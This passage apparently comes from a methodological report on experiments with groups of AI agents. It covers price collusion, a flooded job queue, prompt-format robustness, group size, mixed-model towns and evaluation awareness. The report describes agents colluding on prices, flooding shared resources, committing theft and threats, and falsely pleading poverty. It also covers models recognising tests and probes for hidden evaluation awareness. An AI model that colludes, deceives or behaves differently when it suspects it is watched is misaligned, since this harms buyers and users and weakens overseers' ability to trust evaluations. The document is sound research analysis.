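The results differed by model generation. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but their changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned many of them. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few. The merged fraction for both models fell steeply as the groups grew from 10 to 80. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with high code sharing, though its sharing was high only relative to the other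 models.

Opus 4.8 had mostly learned to avoid the other agents' work, though someone who saw only the merge rates would conclude that it had learned to collaborate. Avoidance works well for many jobs. But neither measure shows whether the product works, and here it did not, because the games ran at the wrong speed for people and had baffling interfaces. Assigning roles, or naming one agent chief executive, made little difference.

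The same agents can succeed or fail depending on whether they can divide the work into separate tasks. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. The work went smoothly while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by using an established compiler for most of the files, chosen at random, so that different agents hit different bugs.

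Larger projects have since succeeded. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop. The August results are therefore a poor guide to how much software a group of agents can now build. But one model ran that project, so it doesn't show how well a thousand agents would work together as equals.

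### Telling coordination from sameness

In an early version of the fantasy-game experiment, 30 agents started work at the same time. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and named it "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model with similar instructions tend to do the same thing, even when they could do almost anything. On that explanation, the shared name is not a convention like the ones in the naming game, although it could easily be reported as one.

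Agents coordinate through communication only if what one does or writes changes what another does. They can give the same answer without influencing each other, just as fifty calculators all show 4 for 2 + 2 without reaching a consensus.

The control condition that separates the two is a run without influence. Researchers give the same model the same prompt and task, but put each copy alone in its own copy of the environment, with no forum, shared files or view of the others' actions. They then pool the choices as if the agents had formed a group. If a fraction q of the isolated copies choose a given option, two random copies both choose it with probability q². Adding this up over all the options gives the match rate to expect from sameness alone:

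expected match rate = Σ q²

If agents in the connected group match more often than isolated copies do, that is evidence of influence. In tasks where agents should do different things, such as choosing which invoice to process next, coordinated agents should match less often than isolated copies.

Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and the 18 agents with the same branch name account for 153 of them, or 35 per cent. If isolated copies also matched in 35 per cent of pairs, the shared environment would have contributed nothing, but Anthropic does not report a run with isolated copies. The simultaneous start makes copying unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A second example is more convincing because it compares agents in different runs, which had no way to influence one another. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several separate runs called their first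 story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

The naming game includes a partial control, because each agent makes its first choice before seeing any other agent's. When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, the agents overwhelmingly chose A at once, so their eventual agreement on A owed much to a preference they already shared. With ten letters that did not include A, the first choices of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no detectable preference. Groups of these agents still agreed on a single letter, so that agreement must have come from interaction.

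Using identical agents can help or harm the joint result, depending on the payoffs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model play single-round games with no messages and no history. They scored each result against a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A score of 0 equalled the equilibrium, 1 was the best possible joint result and −1 was the worst. Gemma 3 12B scored well above 0 in games that rewarded matching, but below −0.5 in games that rewarded choosing differently. The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of game. The prompt told each agent that it was playing against a copy of itself, so some agents may have reasoned about what a copy would do. Repeating the games without that sentence would show how much of the matching occurs without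 such reasoning.

Even a proper control can mislead if researchers run it only once. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of 100 customer-service tasks, with and without a shared store of warnings about failed attempts. On the first attempt at each task the store was empty, so the set-ups were equivalent. The version without the store and one of the versions with it still differed by 10 percentage points in one batch, and not at all in the next. The largest gap between two set-ups was 18 points, but on repetition the other set-up led by 3 points. Seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents report gains smaller than differences of this kind. One run with the channel on and one with it off would not establish such gains, though these results don't refute them, since the amount of noise varies by model and task.

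A company often cannot switch off the channel between deployed agents, but it may have their logs. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game to show what can be learned from logs. Ten agents each name a number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. They cannot talk, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. Riedl compared the real records with two kinds of scrambled record. One shuffles which agent made which guess, which removes any stable roles. The other shifts each agent's record in time, which keeps the agent's habits but breaks the alignment between agents. Patterns that disappear under the time shift must depend on what agents did at the same moment. But they may still come from the feedback that all the agents received, so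 this test cannot replace a run in which agents do not influence each other.

### The flooded job queue

Anthropic also asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

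The 117 accepted jobs are best compared with the number the system could have handled if the agents had taken turns, which Anthropic does not report. The 117 jobs and 2.4 million requests do not give a failure rate because most of the requests were presumably repeats. One such program alone would send 2.4 million in about 22 hours.

Sameness is a plausible cause of the flood. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) gives the general argument. Suppose that N agents share a resource and each decides to use it with probability p. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the variance of the number that use it is

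Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Suppose fifty invoice agents share a supplier database that can serve 25 at a time, and each agent sends a request half the time. If they decide independently, the correlation ρ between their decisions is 0 and the standard deviation of the number of requests is about 3.5, so demand usually stays between 18 and 32. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises to about 11.6. If the agents all reason identically from the same history, they either all send a request or all hold back. Independent random choices therefore protect the database better than having all fifty agents follow the same careful plan.

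The incentives could also have caused the flood of requests. If an agent gets more jobs through by asking more often, even very different agents may all learn to ask constantly. Running the queue with a mixture of models, or changing the rules so that repeated requests bring no advantage, would help to separate the effect of the incentives from the effect of the agents' similarity.

### Matching prices without a private channel

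In Anthropic's pricing experiments, three to eight agents sold the same kind of goods, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to cost. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and their messages are direct evidence of this coordination. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

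Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but the evidence here is weaker. Sellers who compete fiercely also end up with equal prices, just above 10. Copies of one model might work out the same price from the same costs without looking at the board. Or the agents might have colluded tacitly, each following the others' prices and keeping its own high because it expected them to do the same. We would need to know how far above 10 the matched prices were to choose between these explanations, and Anthropic does not report this.

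Sellers could also influence each other through the public board, so this run was not a control without influence. A suitable control would hide the board and check whether the prices still matched. Researchers could also change one seller's listed price and see whether the others followed.

| | Naming game | Fantasy-game project | Job queue | Pricing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Both gain by matching, both lose by differing | No points; a shared goal | Each agent wants its own jobs accepted | Each agent keeps its own profit |
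| Channel | Partner's letter, after each choice | Forum and shared code | None besides the queue | Public prices, with or without private messages |
| Dependence | Each needs its partner to match | Changes to shared files can conflict | Each request takes up shared capacity | Each price affects the others' sales |
| Measure of success | Share of pairs that match | Merged fraction and code sharing | Jobs accepted | For buyers, a price near cost |
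| Run without influence | First choices only | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### What more varied agents would change

Anthropic expects that agents "in the wild will act in higher variance ways than we see here" because they will have different backgrounds, and therefore different contexts, and presumably won't all be Claudes.

Greater variety among agents would most weaken the results that depend on the agents being alike. Agents from several companies, with different instructions and histories, are unlikely to choose one branch name 18 times out of 30. Anthropic also describes agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that all betrayed one another in the same round, and variety should make that shared timing less likely too. Prices that matched without private messages would become less common if identical reasoning caused the match, but not if the agents were following the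 public board. Variety would affect the explicit price agreements less, because sellers with different backgrounds can still see that a price war would hurt them all. It would reduce the flooding of the job queue only if the agents' similarity caused it. The paper's experiments with hidden facts, unreliable sources and conflicting tasks already gave agents different information or goals, so the expectation of greater variety matters less for those experiments.

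The outcome of the naming game is harder to predict for groups that mix models. Every group in the experiment consisted of copies of one model, and different models favoured different letters. A mixed group might take longer to agree, or might adopt the letter favoured by whichever model is least likely to switch. Ashery and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work.

The invoice company should not count on this extra variety, because if it runs fifty copies of one model with the same instructions, only their documents and notes will differ. Anthropic expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. Its results on sameness may therefore describe this company's agents better than those in an open market. The company can check this with little effort by giving the same invoices to isolated copies before connecting them.

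## Testing whether the result survives changes of prompt, model and group

The easiest way to test a finding is to repeat the experiment with a change that should make no difference, which often means editing only a few lines of text. If fifty agents keep a majority opinion when the prompt lists everyone's views with dashes, but drop it when the prompt numbers them, the finding depends on the list format as well as on the majority. There is then no reason to expect it to hold for agents that process invoices in an office.

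### The same instruction written two ways

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested whether the format of a prompt affects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for ten rounds. Each earned 3 points in a round if both cooperated and 1 point if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, it earned 5 and the other got nothing. The prompt included a persona, a short description of what kind of player the model was. One version used two sentences of prose to tell the model to maximise its long-term payoff, study its opponent for exploitable patterns and adjust its strategy. Another put the same points into four bullets. The researchers ran each version 30 times with different random seeds, and agents with the bulleted persona cooperated 76 percentage points less often.

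*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by the same team, reports almost the same gap. Cooperation was 98.2 per cent with the prose prompt and 23.0 per cent with the bulleted one. A researcher who used only one format would have concluded either that GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperates or that it usually betrays.

The two texts differ in emphasis as well as layout. The prose ends by mentioning "staying competitive", while the list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, which may explain part of the gap. The program also counted a reply as a betrayal if it failed twice to find a valid move in it, so a format that produced more garbled replies would look less cooperative. The researchers could check their logs to see whether this happened. Whatever the cause, few people would think to mention such a change when reporting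 a result.

The follow-up also changed how the prompt described the game and how it presented the history of earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
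| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Both Gemini figures in the lower two rows are within the range expected from chance, as are the history figures for Claude and DeepSeek. So most of these changes had little effect, and a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have found nothing alarming. All four models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may respond differently to these changes.

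Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. Switching GPT-5.2 from prose to bullets changed its cooperation against the programs by 27.1 points on average, about a third of the effect between two copies. The effect is probably larger between copies because both receive the new persona, while a program doesn't, and each copy then reacts to the other's betrayals. Claude and Gemini also showed a larger effect between copies, but DeepSeek's effect was 8.8 points smaller between copies than against the programs. Most of the conformity tests with right answers used scripted peers, so they can't show how much a change of wording would matter in a group of real agents.

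### A small audit of the opinion study

Ye and colleagues turn this kind of test into a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It sorts the choices behind a simulation into three levels. The agent level covers the model, its goals, its memory and how it reasons. The interaction level covers who sees what, who acts when, and which actions are available. The system level covers the network that connects the agents and the size and make-up of the group. A separate list covers changes in presentation that don't alter the set-up, such as replacing prose with bullet points. The researchers designed TRAILS for simulations of human society and left out agents that perform tasks, but the same choices arise for both.

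The auditor first states the claim and what would count as it surviving the test. Before seeing any results, the auditor also decides which changes to make and whether each one should affect the finding. A finding that disappears when only the presentation changes is an artefact of the prompt, but if it disappears when agents see fewer opinions, that is a real limit on where it applies.

Such an audit of the opinion study might test the claim that fifty copies of Gemma 3 27B keep a 45-to-5 majority for one side, even though they would reach the other side from an even start. The claim would pass if at least 20 of 25 runs end with the original majority and groups with an even start still end on the other side.

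| Level | Changes to make | Should they matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Reword the request three ways; give the opinions as a list, a table and a count; name both options before the list | No |
| Agent | Allow reasoning; show the agent its own current opinion; use a newer model | Possibly |
| Interaction | Show each agent 10 opinions instead of 49; let all agents answer at once | Possibly |
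| System | Use groups of 10, 50 and 200; replace some agents with copies of another model | Possibly |

De Marzo and colleagues had already done part of this testing by shuffling the names and the order of the list, and by varying the model, the pair of opinions and the group size. The first row lists the easiest of the remaining changes.

The auditor should test whole groups as well as single agents, because a small change in the agents can reverse the group's choice. In the earlier example, which used the opinion study's formula with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the group could stay trapped on B. Suppose a new wording reduces β to 1.5. The probability that an agent chooses A when facing a 45-to-5 majority for B rises only from 8 to 14 per cent, which might look like noise in a test of single agents. But the boundary for trapping falls from about 0.27 to about 0.14. The agents' bias of 0.2 is now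 above that boundary, so the group escapes to A.

Recording more than one outcome also helps. Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents and again switched between bulleted and prose personas. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, in 99.7 per cent of matched cases, so a count of actions would have shown almost no effect. But they chose the same agent to respond to in only 55.1 per cent, and prose personas led them to respond more often to agents who disagreed with them.

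A change that makes no detectable difference is weak evidence of robustness, as the team's two papers show. In the first, doubling the number of posts that GPT-5.2 agents saw raised a measure of like-minded interaction by 0.030, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, the number of posts changed the measure by only 0.001, while activity changed it by 0.068. The papers use different statistical tests, but that can't explain why the effect of the number of posts shrank. An auditor relying on the first paper alone would have wrongly ruled out activity as a factor.

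### Group size

Group size should be tested separately, because a company will often try out five agents before it deploys fifty. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using the naming game with the same memory of five interactions but only two words to choose from, such as "her" and "his". For eleven pairs of words and four models, they compared the word an agent chose first, when its memory was empty, to the word that groups of 24 agreed on across 1,000 runs.

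Groups sometimes amplified their members' initial preference and sometimes reversed it. For example, Llama 3.1 70B agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". Groups of neutral agents also sometimes came to clearly favour one word, as Ashery and colleagues had already found. Which word a group settled on also depended on the model. Agents on all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

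The effect of group size was far from linear. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of 3 agreed on "African" in 59.9 per cent of runs, groups of 10 in 72.0 per cent, groups of 100 in 98.1 per cent and groups of 1,000 in nearly all. Above a critical size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. The critical size was 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

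Flint and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents without running 10,000 language models at once. They obtained the model's probability of choosing each word in every possible memory state, stored these probabilities in a table, and had simulated agents use them to choose words. An agent remembers up to five interactions, and each can leave one of four records because the agent and its partner each choose one of two words. There are therefore 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results.

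Large groups are predictable because chance averages out. If ten agents each pick one of two words at random, a split of 7 to 3 or wider comes up about a third of the time, and the lead then feeds into the agents' memories. With a thousand agents, so lopsided a start practically never happens. Mean-field theory, which physicists developed for large numbers of interacting particles, takes this to the limit. It ignores which agent met which, and follows only the share of the group in each memory state. If x_k is the share in state k, it changes at the rate

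dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term subtracts agents from state k as they interact and update their memories. The second adds the agents that end up in state k, weighting each kind of meeting by how often random pairing would produce it. The equation is deterministic, so the same starting shares always lead to the same outcome.

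A predictable group can still reach different outcomes from different starting points. For some models and word pairs, agreement on either word is stable. In those cases, a large group that starts with empty memories will always reach the favoured word, but one whose memories are already full of the other word can stay with it, much like the trapped groups in the opinion study. However, large Llama groups did not settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

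The invoice company should therefore test at the group size it plans to deploy, and preferably also at half and double that size. It can't use the critical sizes from this study, because they apply to agents that meet at random, remember five exchanges and choose between two words, and no table could list every state of an agent that reads invoices. The general pattern depends less on the setup. It also appeared when agents added short reasons for their choices, and group size had a strong effect in Anthropic's software project, which involved a quite different task.

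### Mixed populations

Every group in that study consisted of copies of one model. The invoice company's agents may deal with a supplier's agents that run on another model, and results from single-model groups don't show how a mixed group will behave. *Emergence World* is the best-known attempt to find out. The company Emergence AI built five copies of a simulated town and put ten agents in each for 15 days. The agents had to earn credits to stay alive, could vote on new rules, and had more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, theft and arson, which the rules forbade. Four towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two agents each on Claude and GPT-5-mini, and three each on Grok and Gemini.

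The all-Claude town recorded no crimes, but according to the company's announcement of *Emergence World*, Claude agents in the mixed town "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". This suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The paper's logs show only three offences by the two Claude agents, all committed by Kade, who threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each. Kade took 4,122 actions in total, while the agent with Kade's role in the all-Claude town took 1,826. At Kade's rate, we would expect about 1.3 offences from that agent, and if offences occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be about one in four. The contrast between the towns is somewhat stronger than this, because the other nine agents in the all-Claude town committed no crimes either.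 But Kade's three offences were part of a single quarrel, so they are closer to one event than to three.

The two towns differed in more than their models. Nobody burned down a Claude agent's home in the all-Claude town, so Kade may have been retaliating rather than picking up its neighbours' habits. Adding a scripted arsonist to an all-Claude town would help separate these explanations. If the Claude agents stole from the arsonist too, provocation alone would be enough to explain what happened.

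Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6 per cent in their own, so mixing models didn't always make behaviour worse. The all-Claude town had no crimes, but an audit of the credit records found 18 cases of its agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times" but doesn't give the number, and it published figures from only one representative run of each. It reports that the broad outcome of each town stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied, but it doesn't say whether Claude agents committed offences in every mixed run. Even the count for the published run is uncertain, since the mixed town has 352 crimes in the announcement and 237 in the paper's breakdown. Fortune (2026) presented the project as a way to see "what kind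 of world each one builds", but one published run per model isn't enough to support that claim.

The number of independent runs matters more than the number of actions in each. A run with thousands of logged actions is only one observation of a town, because the actions depend on one another. If Flora had not started burning buildings, Kade and everyone else might have made different choices later. Chance can also have a large effect in a group of ten agents. In the naming game, groups of ten GPT-4o agents agreed on the less favoured word in 28 per cent of runs, and a researcher who watched only one of those runs could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

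Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the result as well. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* describes it as a company that builds agents and orchestration systems for businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the study to argue that agents need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system follows stated rules. This interest is no reason to dismiss the data, and the company has released its logs and prompts. But the company's announcement draws a broader lesson than the event recorded in the logs, and in the same announcement the company disclaims any causal conclusion about the models.

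A company can't test every mixture of models. There are 286 ways to divide ten agents among four models, even before assigning roles. It makes more sense for the company to test the mixtures it expects to meet, swap which model has which role, and repeat each arrangement many times.

### Robustness and external validity

A result is robust if it survives reasonable changes to how researchers run the experiment. A result can be robust without being externally valid, and externally valid without being robust. Suppose the opinion study passed every test in the audit above. The company could then rule out the tested wordings as the cause of the effect, and it would know that the effect isn't peculiar to one model or group size. It still wouldn't know how an agent would respond to a forged delivery note, because no version of the experiment included one.

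A result that fails the audit may still hold in a particular deployment. If agents follow the majority only when the prompt shows a numbered list, the general claim about conformity is wrong. But the finding is still useful to a company whose software shows verdicts in a numbered list, and the company should test that exact prompt with its own invoices.

The audit also helps the company decide what to measure in the target setting. If the effect depends on how many opinions each agent sees, the company needs to count the verdicts each of its agents can see. If the effect depends on the model, the company needs to find out which models its suppliers run.

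An audit can't detect the influence of anything all its versions share. Each version of the opinion study asks only for an opinion, with nothing at stake, and an agent might recognise every one of them as a test.

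## Checking whether the agents recognise the experiment

An agent can recognise an experiment in two ways. It may know the published study that its task imitates and reproduce the result from memory. Or it may suspect a test and behave as it would under observation, without knowing what the experimenter expects to find. Either can happen without the other. A model that learned about Asch's line experiments in training could recall them while checking real invoices, and an agent that receives an obvious forgery could suspect a test without connecting it to any study.

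### Knowing the published result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measures how often models can identify published experiments. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements that simulations of society should meet, including the agents' unawareness of the experiment (the U). The researchers collected 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They gave the simulations' instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked each model to infer what the simulation was about and what outcome to expect. Three language models judged the answers, counting an answer as recognition if it named the phenomenon and correctly described the mechanism behind it.

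The models recognised the experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases. The paper tabulates the share of cases in which they did not, so the figures below are 100 minus the paper's.

| Type of experiment | Studies | Recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum and dictator games | 16 | 95.2 |
| Public goods and shared resources | 28 | 91.2 |
| Conformity and peer influence | 34 | 83.9 |
| Cooperation, reciprocity and trust | 29 | 77.1 |
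| Opinion dynamics | 57 | 65.6 |
| Coordination games | 8 | 63.3 |
| Emergence of norms and institutions | 27 | 62.5 |
| Markets and prices | 33 | 62.2 |
| Collaboration and division of labour | 22 | 47.2 |
| Open-ended agent societies | 10 | 25.0 |

Some papers did not release their prompts, so the percentages are based on fewer studies than the middle column suggests. The percentage for coordination games appears to be based on only five.

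Conformity experiments are among the easiest to recognise because many of them show the agent a list of wrong answers from other participants, followed by a question. Simulated towns are much harder to recognise because their prompts describe a place and a job, as an invoice agent's prompt would.

These figures measure what models can recognise when asked. Nobody asked the agents in the original experiments to guess the purpose, and many of those agents ran on older or smaller models, so it doesn't follow that 84 per cent of conformity results are contaminated. The researchers also report that recognition rose from 50.8 per cent in a pilot with older models, and conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from the different set of studies.

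Recognising the experiment matters only if it changes what the agents do. To test whether it does, the researchers rebuilt five published simulations, including one on the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, which holds, for example, that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. In the original, agents received a list of who liked whom and decided whether to change their own relationships. Of the groups of three, 60.7 per cent ended in a pattern the theory predicts, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. The rebuilt version gave the agents varied profiles and hid the relationship labels, so they had to work out one another's loyalties from conversation. The share of groups that matched the theory fell to 34.4 per cent.

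The researchers also introduced these changes step by step. Conversation alone made little difference, varying the profiles produced a drop of 14 points, and hiding the theory produced a drop of 26. Since 26 points is the whole drop, the steps were probably cumulative, so hiding the theory would account for about 12 points.

The rebuilt conformity experiment is harder to interpret. In the original, an agent saw how many others had chosen each answer, while in the new version it heard their views in a round-table discussion. The odds that an agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high when it saw the counts. This could be because agents recognised the original experiment, but it could also be because a discussion gives them reasons for the answers and makes the size of the majority less clear.

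An experiment can also be easy to recognise and still give the right result. In an earlier study led by De Marzo, agents joining a network saw each member's friend count, and a few members ended up with very many friends. The PIMMUR researchers hid the counts and had the agents talk to one another instead. The resulting distribution of friends was statistically indistinguishable from the original.

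The best way to test whether recognition causes conformity is to vary whether the agents recognise the experiment and keep the rest of the task the same. The Asch-type test described earlier came close to doing this. Naming the experiment changed the behaviour of gpt-oss-120B but not of two Llama models, so researchers have to repeat the check for each model.

### The dispute over the naming game

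Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised the same problem in 2025 for the naming game, in which agents earn points by choosing the same letter. They argue that its results cannot be distinguished from data leakage, meaning that the models may be reproducing material about such games from their training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that Barrie and Törnberg found that language models often recognised coordination games as experimental tasks. Ashery and colleagues, who ran the naming game, dispute their conclusion.

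The objection is strongest against the finding that the groups reached agreement at all. The prompt openly describes players, rounds and points, and a model trained on text about coordination games will have learned that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. A group of such models could reach agreement by applying this textbook strategy.

Remembering the experiment is a much less convincing explanation of which letter wins. No textbook recommends M over Q, and groups also reached biased agreement on random strings of characters. These small biases must come from training in some sense, since everything a model does comes from its training, but that is different from remembering an experiment's outcome.

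Researchers could test whether agents are remembering the experiment or responding to its rules by reversing the payoffs, so that agents gain when their letters differ and lose when they match. Agents that still converged would be repeating the outcome they remember, while agents that spread out over the ten letters would be responding to the payoffs.

How much leakage matters depends on what the result is used for. Leakage is a serious objection to a claim about how human societies form conventions, because people do not learn language from papers on the naming game. But the invoice company's agents have the same training as the agents in the laboratory. If the laboratory agents learned from game theory to copy a successful partner, the company's agents learned it too. The risk for the company is that its agents do this only when the prompt looks like a game, with a "Player 1" and a table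 of points. Rewriting the task as a choice between two invoice formats, with the same incentives, would test this.

### Measuring suspicion of a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to check, because it can arise in an experiment that is unlike any in the literature. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared several ways of measuring it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage by any of the four models tested, which are now about a year old. They then had to ask whether the models behaved well because they suspected a test.

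Their simplest measure was to search the transcripts for unprompted mentions of being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7 per cent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rates were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. Passing or hypothetical mentions counted, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about what it recognised.

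They also show the model its finished transcript and ask it directly whether the transcript came from an evaluation. This shows what the model can work out when asked. But the question itself raises the possibility of a test, so a "yes" doesn't show that the model had thought of it earlier.

The third measure compared the simulations with deployment. The institute had logs of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers gave each model two transcripts, one from these logs and one from a simulation, and asked which was more likely to be the test. A model that can't tell them apart will be right about half the time.

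This comparison also showed that the simulated tools and users were fairly convincing, and that the sabotage tasks made the simulation recognisable. A language model summarised the tasks in the real logs, and the researchers ran those ordinary tasks in the simulated environment. The best model distinguished the resulting transcripts from real ones only 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. When the researchers put the sabotage scenarios in the same environment, the models identified them as simulated with high accuracy, often pointing out that the situation was unusually sensitive.

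The invoice company could copy this design by comparing real invoices in the working system, real invoices in a simulated system, and test invoices in the simulated system. If only the test invoices look artificial to the agents, building a better copy of the accounts software will not help.

An experiment represents deployment best when agents are as suspicious of being tested as they would be at work. The company shouldn't aim for zero suspicion, because agents also suspect tests in ordinary use. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that Qwen3.5-27B voiced suspicion of an evaluation in 9.5 per cent of a sample of real user conversations, though some of those users may really have been testing the model.

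### Suspicion that the agent does not state

Statements in the reasoning give only a lower bound on awareness. Donnelly and colleagues illustrate this with the institute's results for two successive Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6, so counting only those mentions would have wrongly suggested that the newer model recognised evaluations less often.

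In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that both voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use, and it expects the difficulty to grow as models improve, according to its statement in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*. The new models may recognise more tests, or they may mention their suspicions more readily. Either way, a conformity result from an older Claude model needs rechecking before anyone applies it to agents running on Fable 5.2.

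A model may recognise an experiment without saying so, so researchers have tried to detect recognition from the model's internal activity, usually with a linear probe. To build one, they take pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", record the model's internal activity for each, and average the differences. This average gives a direction in the space of internal states, and the probe scores any new prompt by how far the model's state lies along it.

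In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built such probes for six open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random user prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. But its scores correlated only weakly with what the models wrote. The correlation never reached 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a probe pointing in a random direction.

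This could mean that models recognise tests more often than their answers show, or that the probes detect something else. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* supports the second explanation. The paper varied the format of prompts separately from their purpose and found that probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks. Such a probe would flag most conformity tests because they are multiple-choice questions, whether or not the model recognised them as tests.

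To test whether such tools detect unstated awareness, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Donnelly and colleagues created some by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared, using ten probes and two other kinds of method, but none worked reliably. For now, a company that wants to know whether its agents recognise a test has to use several imperfect measures and check whether they agree.

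### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Agents that suspect they are in an experiment can affect its result if they behave differently from other agents. Studies that sort runs by what the model said about being tested often find a large difference in behaviour. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a model refused 63.3 per cent of the time when it had spontaneously mentioned being evaluated and 36.3 per cent of the time when it had not.

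The 27-point difference in refusal rates may not be an effect of suspicion. The groups depend on whether the model voiced suspicion, and whatever made it suspicious may also have made it refuse. Suppose a researcher sends 50 crude and 50 subtle harmful requests, and the model refuses 70 per cent of the crude ones and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, whether or not it voices suspicion. If it voices suspicion at 30 of the crude requests and 5 of the subtle ones, it will refuse 22 of the 35 requests it found suspicious (63 per cent) and 23 of the other 65 (35 per cent). The gap in this invented example is about as large as the observed one.

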